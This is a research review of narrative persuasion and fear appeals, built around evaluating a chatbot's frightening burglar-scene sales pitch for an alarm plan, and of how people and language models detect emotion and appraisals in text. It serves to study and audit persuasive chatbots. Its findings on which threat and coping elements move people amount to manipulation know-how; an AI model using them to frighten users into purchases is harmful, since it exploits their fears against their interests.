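Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, objects that the researchers did not measure the same people's beliefs before and after the episode. The group that answered first might have been more inclined to believe conspiracy theories from the start, which would have hidden a real effect. That is possible in a study of 78 people, but it is less likely to have happened twice, since the researchers assigned people to groups at random and the second sample was twice as large.

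Nera and colleagues suggest that the *X-Files* episode failed to persuade because it relied on alien technology and offered few good arguments. They contrast it with the film *JFK*, which has no supernatural elements and which its director presented as the product of rigorous research. An earlier study found that *JFK* did affect viewers' beliefs about Kennedy's assassination. Plausibility also depends on the audience. Viewers who already believed in conspiracies found the *X-Files* episode more realistic and, apparently for that reason, enjoyed it more. A burglar on the stairs is much more plausible than an alien plot, and probably even more so to a parent who already worries about burglars.

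### How large the effects are

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a better idea of the size of these effects. Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014), in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*, combined 76 articles to test whether people who are more transported by a story hold views more consistent with it. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, tested whether exposure to a story changes people's views. Their analysis of beliefs covered 37 studies and 7,376 people. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* addressed a similar question with 25 studies of health messages.

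*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covers 77 experiments on film, television and radio, with 24,380 participants. Most compared a story against either no message or an unrelated one. Fewer tested whether a story persuades better than a non-narrative message with equivalent content.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Van Laer and colleagues | More against less transported people | Correlation of 0.26 with beliefs, 0.44 with attitudes, 0.31 with intentions |
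| Braddock and Dillard | Exposure to a story | Correlation of 0.17 with beliefs, 0.19 with attitudes, 0.17 with intentions, 0.23 with behaviour |
| *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | Health stories | Correlation of 0.06 with persuasion overall |
| Rahmani and colleagues | A story against no message or an unrelated one | 0.24 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.33) |
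| Rahmani and colleagues | A story against a non-narrative message | 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval −0.13 to 0.60) |

An effect of 0.24 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 59th percentile. Braddock and Dillard's estimate for beliefs is somewhat larger, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the two groups are equal in size.

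The highest numbers in the table, from van Laer and colleagues, concern how absorbed readers were, not the effect of giving someone a story. People often report their absorption and their opinions in the same session, and someone in a good mood might rate both more highly. Van Laer and colleagues found a sign of this problem. Studies that used a questionnaire other than Green and Brock's reported much stronger relationships, apparently because most of them first asked about feelings in positively worded questions. The analysis supported one important part of the theory, that more absorbed people have fewer critical thoughts, but the correlation was only −0.20. There was too little data to analyse behaviour.

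Stories seem to have less influence outside the laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, and the field estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The medium may also matter. In the meta-analysis of health messages, audio and video stories had significant effects but printed stories did not, so results about films may not apply to a chatbot that writes text.

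The last row of the table matters most for judging what stories add. When a story is compared with no message at all, the effect of any facts it conveys is counted as an effect of the story, so a fair test needs a non-narrative message with the same information. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 such experiments. Their best estimate favours stories, but the data are compatible with no advantage. For beliefs, the estimated difference was almost exactly zero. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that stories may help mainly by attracting people who would have avoided a lecture. None of the experiments comparing the two kinds of message could test this, because none let people decline to watch.

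Stories and statistics may also influence different things. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, a meta-analysis of health research, links statistics to beliefs and attitudes, and stories to intentions. Its explanation is that belief depends mainly on thinking, whereas intention is more closely tied to feeling. If so, the alarm scene might make a mother more willing to sign a contract without making her think burglary is more common. An evaluator who asked only about her beliefs would miss this effect.

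A story's length may also affect how well it persuades. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, found inconclusive evidence on whether corrections work better as stories. Some experiments that found no effect used short messages typical of social media, which may be too brief for readers to become absorbed in the story. Some positive results came from comparing stories with no correction. A chatbot's reply may be as short as a social media post, but the chatbot can continue the story over many replies.

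### Vivid detail without a story

Vivid detail might make a story persuasive even without a plot. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (Taylor and Thompson, 1982) reviewed experiments that compared concrete wording with dull wording, messages with and without pictures, and video with print, and found little support for the common assumption that vivid information is persuasive. Individual case histories did tend to influence people more than statistics did, but case histories differ from statistics in many ways besides vividness, and people may make poor use of figures.

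Taylor and Thompson pointed out that participants in an experiment usually have to attend to whatever the researcher gives them. In everyday life, a vivid message might get attention that a dull one would not, which resembles Rahmani and colleagues' suggestion about stories. In a later experiment, described in *Vividness Can Undermine the Persuasiveness of Messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) reported that vivid and plain messages were equally persuasive when people had to pay close attention. But when people were free to pay less attention, the vivid messages were less persuasive than the plain ones, apparently because the colourful details distracted people from the point.

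*Figural Vividness and Persuasion* (Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin, 2011) found that vivid language made a strong argument more persuasive when it described the central point and less persuasive when it described side issues. In the sales pitch for the alarm, detail about the man outside the daughter's room helps because he is the danger the alarm is supposed to prevent. Vivid detail about the kitchen tiles would probably weaken the pitch.

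Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988), in *The Vividness Effect: Elusive or Illusory?*, found that colourful language did not change people's attitudes more than plain language, although people expected it to be more persuasive. This is another reason not to rely on raters' opinions of how persuasive a message is.

The best-known claim about the power of a single case is the identifiable victim effect, which is that people give more to help one specific person than to help a large number described by statistics. *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports an experiment in which people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38 out of the $5 they had been paid. People who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Those who received both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to weaken the appeal of Rokia's story.

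Later evidence is much weaker. *The Identifiable Victim Effect: A Meta-Analytic Review* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found a correlation of only 0.05. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated the 2007 work with about 1,000 people and found no difference between responses to the girl and to the statistics. The original result may depend on circumstances that the replication did not reproduce, but an evaluator should not assume that a message is persuasive just because it describes one named child.

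### Predicting absorption from a text

A small test by Green and Brock nearly separates the effect of an event from the effect of the detail around it. They rewrote "Murder at the Mall" as "Bubbles in the Mall", in which nobody attacks Katie and she is overcome with giggles at a clown blowing bubbles. The new version was as long as the old one and kept much of its imagery and social interaction. Among 38 students, average absorption in the story was 73.9 for the murder version and 62.3 for the bubbles version. The change of event probably accounts for most of this difference, since much of the descriptive detail was the same. The test did not measure beliefs, so it does not show that the murder version was more persuasive.

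The events in a text therefore help predict how absorbing it will be, but readers of the same text vary widely. In the first of the four main experiments, scores for the story about a child's murder ranged from 41 to 103, a range five times as large as the average difference between that story and the one about a clown with bubbles. What people read before the story can matter too, as the film reviews showed.

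Van Laer and colleagues estimated how well features of a story predict transportation. The correlations were 0.20 for characters the audience can identify with, 0.27 for a lifelike story and 0.29 for a plot that is easy to imagine. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so even an easily imagined plot accounts for only about 8% of the variation in transportation. Traits of the audience predicted transportation about as well, with correlations of 0.30 for a general tendency to become absorbed in stories and 0.21 for familiarity with the subject.

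Evaluators have no settled list of story features to look for. De Graaf, Sanders and Hoeken (2016), in *Characteristics of narrative interventions and health effects*, reviewed research on the content, form and context of health stories. They called for more work on which characteristics matter because the stories and their effects varied so much.

An evaluator can still check a chatbot's replies for characters, a sequence of events and a believable threat. Like a word count, this is more useful for comparing models than for judging a single reply, because the same story absorbs some readers and not others. One mother may read the alarm scene and picture her own stairs, while another, who lives in a ninth-floor flat with no back door, may picture nothing and ask about the price.

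## How threatening messages persuade

The plain-scene alarm message is both a story and a fear appeal, which is a message that presents a threat to move people towards a recommended action. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* (Demirtaş-Madran, 2021) lists purchasing, voting and stopping a habit among the actions that such messages recommend. Most of the research concerns health campaigns, whose designers usually want people to do something that is good for them, but a company selling a $90 plan can use the same structure.

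### The four parts of a fear appeal

A complete fear appeal addresses four beliefs, two about the threat and two about the remedy. The beliefs about the threat concern how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to the reader (susceptibility). The beliefs about the remedy concern whether it works (response efficacy) and whether the reader can carry it out (self-efficacy), which together make up coping efficacy.

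Teye-Kwadjo (2022), in *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*, illustrates the four with thoughts a reader might have during the pandemic, none of which mentions a feeling. "COVID-19 can kill me" expresses severity, and "I can contract COVID-19" expresses susceptibility. The other two thoughts are that staying at home reduces the risk and that the reader is able to do so.

The messages can be just as plain. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) quotes a 1984 study in which both versions of a message said that one woman in fourteen develops breast cancer. The version meant to increase susceptibility added, "So every woman may get breast cancer. You also run that risk!" This makes the statistic personal without using an emotional word, although a lexicon might score the topic words "cancer" and "risk."

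### Protection motivation theory

In the 1950s, psychologists treated fear as an unpleasant state that people want to end. On this view, people should be drawn to advice that relieves their fear, but a message that is too frightening might drive them away. *Appeal to fear in health care* (Simpson, 2017) describes a well-known 1953 experiment by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach in which a mildly frightening message worked better than a very frightening one.

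Ronald Rogers shifted attention from the feeling to the reader's judgements with protection motivation theory, which he proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983. The revised theory has three steps:

1. The reader appraises the threat, weighing its severity and her own susceptibility against whatever is attractive about carrying on as before.
2. She appraises the remedy, weighing whether it works and whether she can carry it out against what it would cost her.
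3. The two appraisals together determine how motivated she is to protect herself, and this motivation leads to action.

Fear can make a threat seem worse, but in this theory a calm reader can also decide to act. The mother who reads the alarm message can conclude, without feeling afraid, that a stranger outside her daughter's room would be a disaster. The message never mentions the price or the three-year contract, so in the theory's second step she is likely to favour the plan.

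### The extended parallel process model

Kim Witte gave fear a larger role in her extended parallel process model of 1992. She built on Howard Leventhal's distinction between danger control, in which people deal with the threat, and fear control, in which they deal with their own fear. The model works as follows:

1. The reader judges the threat. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect her, she ignores the message.
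2. If the threat seems serious and likely, she becomes afraid, and the fear motivates her to consider the remedy.
3. If she believes that the remedy works and that she can carry it out, she follows the advice. This is danger control.
4. If she doubts either, she reduces the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or dismissing the message as exaggerated. This is fear control.

Crossing high and low threat with high and low coping efficacy gives four predictions:

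| Reader's beliefs | Predicted response | The mother reading the alarm message |
|---|---|---|
| High threat, high coping efficacy | Danger control | Signs up for the plan |
| High threat, low coping efficacy | Fear control | Thinks she could never afford an alarm, and tells herself that burglars don't come to her street |
| Low threat, high coping efficacy | Little action | Agrees that alarms work, but sees no need for one |
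| Low threat, low coping efficacy | No response | Asks about something else |

Witte and her colleagues also used the model to calculate a score by subtracting a person's perceived threat from their perceived coping efficacy. A positive score indicates danger control, and a negative score indicates fear control.

Subtracting the threat score from the coping-efficacy score loses information. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, used a short version of Witte's questionnaire, with four statements about the threat and four about coping, so each total runs from 4 to 20. A reader who scores 18 for threat and 20 for coping efficacy gets +2, and Witte's model predicts that she will act. A reader who scores 4 and 6 also gets +2, but she sees no threat, so the model predicts no response. The highest possible score, +16, goes to someone who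 is confident about the remedy and sees no danger. The subtraction also assumes that one point of coping efficacy exactly cancels one point of threat, which nothing in the model justifies. An evaluator who surveys readers should report the two totals separately.

Other critics have questioned the model itself. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (Hominski and Lin, 2026) summarises a critique by Lucy Popova, who found no unequivocal support for the model's full set of 12 propositions. She argued that traits such as anxiety may affect behaviour directly, whatever a person thinks of the remedy. Moussaoui and colleagues cite a four-country study in which smokers who reacted more strongly against cigarette warnings were slightly more likely to try to quit. If people can resent a warning and still act on it, fear control and danger control can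 happen together.

### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, in what was then the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals. They compared threatening messages with milder messages, neutral messages or no message. The threatening messages were more persuasive by 0.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35), averaged over attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This is close to the 0.24 that Rahmani and colleagues found for stories compared with no message or an unrelated one.

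The results differed according to which part of the threat a message stressed. The table gives 95% intervals in standard deviations.

| What the message stressed | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 0.06 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.42 |
| Susceptibility only | −0.51 to 1.47 | 0.15 to 0.59 | 0.01 to 0.88 |
| Both | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.63 |

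All three kinds of message changed people's intentions, but for messages that stressed only severity, the data do not rule out zero effect on behaviour. The alarm scene mostly stresses severity, because it describes a terrible event and gives no reason to think it likely. Even so, a chatbot may be able to turn the mother's intention to buy an alarm into a purchase, because it can take the order in the same conversation, whereas a health campaign has to influence people who may not act until weeks later. Signing a contract is also a single act, and fear appeals had about twice the effect on one-time actions (0.43) as on repeated ones such as exercise (0.21).

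Beyond a certain point, more frightening content did not work better. In the 21 samples that compared highly threatening messages with moderately threatening ones, the difference in effect was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. An advertisement for burglar alarms that shows a man on the stairs might therefore sell no more alarms if he held a knife.

Researchers measured fear in only 71 of the 248 samples, so most of these studies cannot show whether fear was responsible for the persuasion. In those 71, the threatening messages raised fear by one standard deviation. Road safety research shows why fear and persuasion need to be measured separately. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message about driving and feeling afraid. Yet in the analysis by Tannenbaum and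 colleagues, driving messages had a persuasive effect of only 0.11, which was not clearly different from zero.

Two features of the alarm message remain largely untested. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not examine whether people respond differently to a threat from a company that profits from their fear, because too few studies described the source in enough detail. They also leave threats to children and partners to future research. Their data include one relevant experiment, which Powell ran with men in 1965. A threat to the listener's family shifted attitudes by 0.84 standard deviations in the intended direction, while a threat to the listener himself shifted them by 0.52 in the opposite direction. Each comparison involved only 28 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

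### Whether threat helps when coping efficacy is low

Researchers on both sides of the main dispute agree that information about coping is useful. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, converted results from a meta-analysis that Witte and Mike Allen published in 2000. Statements that the remedy works had effects of 0.28 on attitudes, 0.34 on intentions and 0.26 on behaviour. Statements that people can carry out the remedy had effects of 0.23, 0.35 and 0.25, respectively. Witte and Allen recommended including such information in fear appeals and warned that threats could backfire with people who do not believe they can avert the danger.

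Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and Robert Ruiter hold that a threat changes behaviour only when coping efficacy is high, and that otherwise it is useless or provokes defensive reactions. In their 2013 meta-analysis, fear appeals had an average effect on behaviour of 0.11 across eight comparisons, which was not statistically significant. When coping efficacy was high, the effect was 0.31 across six comparisons. In a 2018 article, Kok and colleagues called confidence in fear appeals a "false belief". The article drew at least seven published commentaries. Teye-Kwadjo agrees with Kok and recommends that campaigns describe the benefits of acting instead of the dangers of not acting.

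Tannenbaum and colleagues, by contrast, found that fear appeals with a coping statement had an effect of 0.43 and those without one still had an effect of 0.21. No type of message they examined backfired on average. Simpson objects that they merged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single figure, but they also analysed the three separately. His stronger objection is that comparing a fear appeal with a weaker message or none does not show that it beats other ways of changing behaviour, such as teaching people how to cope.

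The two sides disagree partly because a reader can have high coping efficacy even when the message contains no coping statement. A smoker who reads about lung cancer already knows that the remedy is to quit, and may feel able to. Many of the readers behind the 0.21 figure therefore supplied their own coping information. Testing the claim about low coping efficacy requires people who doubt that the remedy works or that they can carry it out.

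Bigsby and Albarracín came closer to such a test by separating messages that did not mention coping from messages that were discouraging about it. Across 158 comparisons of intentions or behaviour, the average effect was 0.31. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they stated that the remedy works and 0.18 when they did not mention this. The effect was 0.23 when they stated that the remedy does *not* work well, and 0.09 (interval −0.05 to 0.23) when they stated that it is hard to carry out. Discouraging messages did not backfire on average, but only 17 comparisons included messages that the remedy works poorly, and only 10 included messages that it is hard to carry out.

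Individual experiments have found larger effects. In a study of messages urging people with bulimia to seek help, a threat combined with encouraging coping information increased help-seeking by 1.40 standard deviations, whereas the same threat with discouraging information reduced it by 0.60. Each figure comes from 22 people. A threat without coping information usually persuades people a little, at least in experiments. Whether it backfires among people who feel helpless is unclear, because few studies have made people feel helpless and then measured their behavior.

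In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, reassuring people that they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.29 with this reassurance and 0.31 without it, which contradicts the usual advice to tell people both that the remedy works and that they can carry it out. However, only one of the 84 manuscripts had varied reassurance on its own. If the result holds, the alarm seller's most useful coping claim is that the plan works, and saying that it is easy to join would add little.

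### Later experiments

Limbu and Huhmann (2024), in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, reviewed 54 studies and found mixed results. Of the 13 that tested attitudes to vaccination, nine found a statistically significant effect, though not always a favourable one. Of the 38 that tested intentions, 18 found a significant increase and four found a negligible or negative effect. Fear appeals raised intentions in about 82% of studies in non-Western countries and 35% of those in Western countries. Limbu and Huhmann called for more research on whether people actually get vaccinated.

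Counting significant results is a crude method, because a study too small to detect an effect counts as a failure. Many of the studies also compared messages about the dangers of refusing a vaccine with messages about the benefits of accepting it. Such a study can show that a threat works no better than a promise, but not that the threat has no effect.

Hominski and Lin avoided this problem by using a facts-only message as the baseline in an experiment with 440 US students. A second group read the facts followed by a threat, and a third read the facts, a threat and a hopeful ending. Among unvaccinated students, the three messages led to similar intentions to get vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The messages also produced similar emotional responses in the full sample, so the experiment provides little evidence about how frightening messages affect people. Students' existing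 views of vaccines predicted their intentions better than their emotional responses did.

Adding coping information does not always help either. Moussaoui and colleagues tested a Red Cross online course on preventing heart disease, cancer and other chronic diseases. One group saw only videos about the dangers of unhealthy habits. Two others also received advice on changing those habits, one before the videos and one after. Among the 230 people analysed, nearly all from Mexico, the groups did not differ in their intention to change. The researchers had planned the study to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. People who felt more able to cope had stronger intentions to change, but the advice did not make participants feel more able.

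Research on other subjects is less common. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment in which about 1,500 people saw different computer-security warnings or none. A prominent, highly threatening warning produced more fear and stronger intentions than a less prominent, milder one. The two warnings differed in both prominence and threat, so the content of the threat may not explain the whole effect.

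### A fear appeal inside an interactive story

A chatbot can let users take part in a threatening story, and one trial tested something similar. In *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues (2022) gave Dutch university students an online story about drinking too much, with the reader as the main character. Some students could choose what the character did and so affect the ending, while others read matching stories without any control. The harm from drinking came either soon or in the long term. The researchers expected that making the choices would leave students more confident about limiting their drinking in real life, and therefore more willing to do so.

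Among the 123 students analysed, having control over the story changed neither confidence nor intentions, and it made no difference whether the harm was immediate or distant. Students who felt more confident did intend to drink less. The trial was labelled "randomized", but the first students to enrol all got control and the later ones did not, which weakens the result. Every student also received the fear appeal, so the trial can test whether control over the story added anything, but not whether the threatening story persuaded anyone.

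### What to code in a message

Evaluators can use a method from fear-appeal research to describe threatening content without counting emotional words. Bigsby and Albarracín asked trained coders to record whether each message said that the remedy works, said that it doesn't, or left the question open, and to do the same for whether people can carry it out. For example, the coders counted "It'll be easy, don't worry" as encouraging. Their agreement averaged 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, so people can apply such rules consistently, though this doesn't show that a program can.

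For a sales chatbot, the coding needs more detail. The difference between severity and susceptibility is a reason to record what the harm is and how likely the message makes it seem. Threats to the reader and threats to the reader's family may work differently, so coders should also note who is in danger. How soon the harm would come is worth recording too, although the drinking trial found no effect of timing. The coders should then list every remedy that the message names and every reasonable one that it omits. Applied to the plain-scene message, the scheme gives these results:

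| Question | Plain-scene message |
|---|---|
| Who is threatened? | The reader's daughter, and the reader |
| What is the harm? | A stranger reaches the daughter's room; the message leaves the rest to the reader |
| How soon? | "One night", with no date |
| How likely? | No figure and no local information |
| Which remedies does it name? | The Premier plan |
| Does it say that the remedy works? | Only by implication: staff "send someone", but the message does not say how quickly |
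| Does it say that the reader can carry it out? | It suggests signing up, without mentioning the price or the contract |
| Which remedies does it omit? | A $30 plan from a competitor, a better lock, keeping the phone upstairs |

The emotional-word message would have almost nothing in the first four rows, because it mentions no event, victim or probability. Coding therefore ranks the messages in the opposite order from the word-counting tools. However, coding describes a message without measuring its effect, and in experiments with language models, fear appeals have been associated with less belief change.

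The list of omitted remedies is the hardest part to code because it requires knowledge not in the text. It is also the part health research is least likely to supply. In Witte's model, danger control succeeds whenever the reader follows the advice, which is reasonable if the advice is to get a vaccine she needs. In a sales message, the same process can lead a frightened reader to buy whatever the seller recommends.

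Simpson describes the basic form of a fear appeal as "X is something to fear; therefore Y should be implemented to prevent X." He treats the argument as a fallacy when its premises are false, and criticises some chiropractors for using fear to sell treatment for an unproven disorder. The alarm message could pass this test if burglary is a real danger on the mother's street and the Premier plan does help. It would still give her no reason to choose the Premier plan over the $30 one. She also has a free remedy, which is to take her phone upstairs at night.

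## Reading situations from text automatically

Trained people can read the alarm scene and record who is in danger and which remedy the message offers. An evaluator with thousands of chatbot replies needs a program that can do the same, and that program has to judge events. Seyeditabari, Tabari and Zadrozny (2018) observe in their review, *Emotion Detection in Text*, that people express emotion mostly by describing the situation that provoked it.

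*Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with two texts, "the tyrant passed away" and "my dog passed away". Both report a death in nearly the same words, but the first suggests relief and the second sadness. A program needs some information about tyrants and dogs to detect this difference.

### Event lists and hidden words

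Some early systems replaced the list of emotional words with a list of emotional events. In 2011, Alexandra Balahur and colleagues built one called EmotiNet. They started from about a thousand accounts in an international survey that had asked some 3,000 people to describe situations in which they felt joy, fear, anger or another major emotion. The team extracted who did what to whom from a selection of these accounts and stored each action with its emotion. They then added related verbs so the list would match more sentences. In 2014, another team asked 30 people for events that provoke emotion and searched the web for similar ones.

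Seyeditabari and colleagues considered EmotiNet promising but too small for general use, and too rigid because each entry could record only an actor, an action, an object and an emotion. The alarm scene would not fit this format because "man opens door" is an ordinary event, and the details that make it frightening, the daughter's room and the phone downstairs, come in later sentences.

Later systems learned from labelled examples. *CEFER* (Khoshnam, Baraani-Dastjerdi and Liaghatdar, 2022) sorted tweets into eight emotions by combining BERT, an early language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence, with a dictionary of words that express or imply emotions. The combination performed 5% better than BERT-type models alone on explicit emotions and 3% better on implicit ones, which remained harder to detect.

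Researchers can also test for implicit emotion by hiding the emotional words. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) gives current chatbots social media posts in which people disclose their feelings, masks each emotion word, and asks the models to fill it in. The writer's own word is the right answer, so nobody has to guess what the writer felt. However, someone who names a feeling in a post may leave other clues to it, whereas a salesperson can write a scene that never had an emotional word in it.

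Recent models still do worse when people conceal their emotions. In Chinese-language tests in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), GPT-5 scored 66.94 on apparent emotions and 57.60 on hidden ones. Gemini fell from 67.32 to 57.23, and Claude from 66.95 to 48.16. In English, no model scored above 38.33 on hidden emotions. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without explaining why, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models recognised that something was wrong but labelled the reply as hurt, when the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. This task concerns a speaker's concealed feelings, so a model that fails it might still recognise that a burglar is frightening.

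### Appraisals as a coding sheet

Another approach is to label the appraisals that lead to an emotion. Troiano and colleagues asked English speakers to describe an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, and to rate it from 1 to 5 on 21 appraisals, such as how sudden it was and whether they could influence it. They collected 6,600 descriptions. For 1,200 of these, five other people read the text and guessed the writer's ratings.

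A program for this task takes a description of an event and outputs 21 numbers. Its error is the distance between those numbers and the ratings of the person who lived through the event. This is a stricter test than agreement among readers, who can all make the same mistake.

The table rates the plain-scene message on eight of the 21 items, from the point of view of a mother who imagines herself in the scene. The ratings are a hand-coded illustration and do not come from a model.

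| Appraisal | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The event is sudden | 5 | A stranger enters at night without warning |
| It is unpleasant | 5 | He goes upstairs towards her child |
| It has important consequences for her | 5 | Her daughter may be in danger |
| It requires an immediate response | 5 | He has already reached the room |
| She can influence what happens | 2 | She is in the house, but her phone is downstairs |
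| Someone else is influencing what happens | 5 | The man decides what to do next |
| Her own behaviour caused it | 1 to 3 | She may or may not have locked the door |
| It violates laws or social norms | 5 | He has entered someone's home at night |

According to Troiano and colleagues, an event that is unpleasant, unexpected and hard to control could produce fear. The coding therefore points to fear even though the message has no emotional words. Changing "a man" to "your sister" would lower most of the ratings without changing the count of emotional words.

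Appraisals help a program detect emotion only if they add to what it can already infer. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes a 2020 project that detected appraisals reliably but failed to use them to predict emotions any better. With their larger collection, Troiano and colleagues did improve emotion classification.

### How accurately models rate appraisals

An LLM judge is a language model that labels or scores text in place of a human rater. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on the 1,200 descriptions. They masked the words that named the target emotion, listed the 21 appraisals and asked the model to rate each appraisal with a whole number from 1 to 5.

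GPT-4's root mean square error, a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.45 points, compared with 1.57 for individual human readers. A smaller model that Troiano and colleagues had trained for the task had an error of 1.40. All three errors are large for a five-point scale. If the true ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, answering 3 every time would give an error of 1.41. The real ratings are not spread evenly, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows that a model can match human readers and still be inaccurate.

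Combining several raters should help if they make different mistakes, as people do. When Ruder and colleagues took the most common answer from each group of five people, the human error fell to 0.99. They report a similar improvement for five answers from GPT-4, from 1.61 to 1.12, but that is hard to reconcile with their own reliability test. In that test, GPT-4's repeated answers to the same text differed from each other by only about 0.61, so they must have shared most of their error, which voting cannot remove. On those figures, removing all the variation between answers would reduce the error only to about 1.55.

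Short texts were hardest for both people and GPT-4. Errors fell as descriptions got longer, then levelled off at around 400 to 500 characters. The alarm scene has 175 characters, and the whole message, including the sales pitch, has fewer than 300.

Newer models do not seem to be much more accurate. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 longer accounts of emotional events, with the writers' ratings on 22 appraisals, and had five observers rate each of 500 accounts. The error was 0.357 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.365 for GPT-5.2 and 0.389 for the human observers. If these are fractions of the distance from 1 to 5, they equal 1.43, 1.46 and 1.56 points, almost the same as GPT-4 and the human readers in the earlier study. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different stories. Part of the error may be unavoidable, because a short account leaves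 out much of what its writer knew.

The models were best at judging whether an event mattered to the person and worst at judging accountability (who was responsible), control and certainty. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and two other models also had difficulty linking particular emotions to judgements of responsibility. In the alarm scene, a judge that recognised an unpleasant event but missed the mother's lack of control might confuse a frightening scene with an irritating one.

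Longer instructions can make a judge less accurate. When Ruder and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the emotion as well as rate the appraisals, its error on the appraisals rose from 1.12 to 1.22. Sun and colleagues found that models also did worse at naming negative emotions after reading their own explanations of how the person had appraised the event. GPT-5.2's score fell by 0.103 and Claude's by 0.055, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added emotions. The explanations tended to use exaggerated emotional language, so a judge asked to explain the alarm scene before scoring it may score how dramatic the explanation is instead of how dramatic the scene is.

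A single score also hides differences between readers. Sun and colleagues tested whether four smaller models could predict which appraisals people would disagree about, and the models did little better than chance. A model used as a judge might score the alarm scene sensibly for an average parent but fail to predict that a mother in a ninth-floor flat will read it differently.

### Scoring stories in online arguments

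Narrativity needs to be coded separately. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to score it and applied them to ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their view.

Seven students labelled 620 posts and comments as stories or non-stories. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.40, but the disagreement was systematic, since some students consistently applied a stricter idea of what counts as a story. Nabhani and colleagues therefore preserved the disagreement by scoring each text by the share of students who called it a story. A comment that four of the seven called a story scored 0.57, whereas a majority vote would have recorded a yes.

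Smaller groups of the same students rated six features from 1 to 5. Three concern the text: agency (consistent characters who drive the action), event sequencing (the order of events in time) and world making (a setting). The others concern the reader: suspense about what will happen, curiosity about missing details of past events, and surprise. Only 8.7% of the texts had much world making, so the researchers dropped that feature.

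On 124 texts held back for testing, the graded story classifier had an average error of 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers converted its scores into yes-or-no answers, it was right 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a classifier trained on majority votes. The feature classifiers' accuracy ranged from 75.8% for surprise to 87.1% for event sequencing.

Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model from Meta that received only a definition of each feature, detected stories almost as well as the trained classifier. It scored 0.830 against the classifier's 0.842 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. For suspense, it scored 0.197 against 0.771. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model or a fuller prompt might do better, but an evaluator should not assume that a model that can detect stories can also judge how suspenseful they are.

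The alarm scene would probably rate highly for agency, because one man drives the action, and for event sequencing, because he does four things in order. It should also rate highly for suspense, because it ends before the outcome is known. It would rate lower for curiosity, because there is little mystery about what has already happened.

Nabhani and colleagues then scored 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015 and tested which features predicted a delta, allowing for comment length and differences between the people involved. The table gives their results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that comments with more of a feature were more likely to earn a delta, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely to.

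| Feature | Graded score (per standard deviation) | Yes/no label (present against absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 1.57 | 1.86 |
| Curiosity | 1.82 | 2.05 |
| Suspense | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Event sequencing | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Agency | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Surprise | 0.89 | 1.51 |

About 1.1% of comments in the forum earned a delta. At that base rate, an odds ratio of 1.57 would raise the chance of earning one to about 1.8%.

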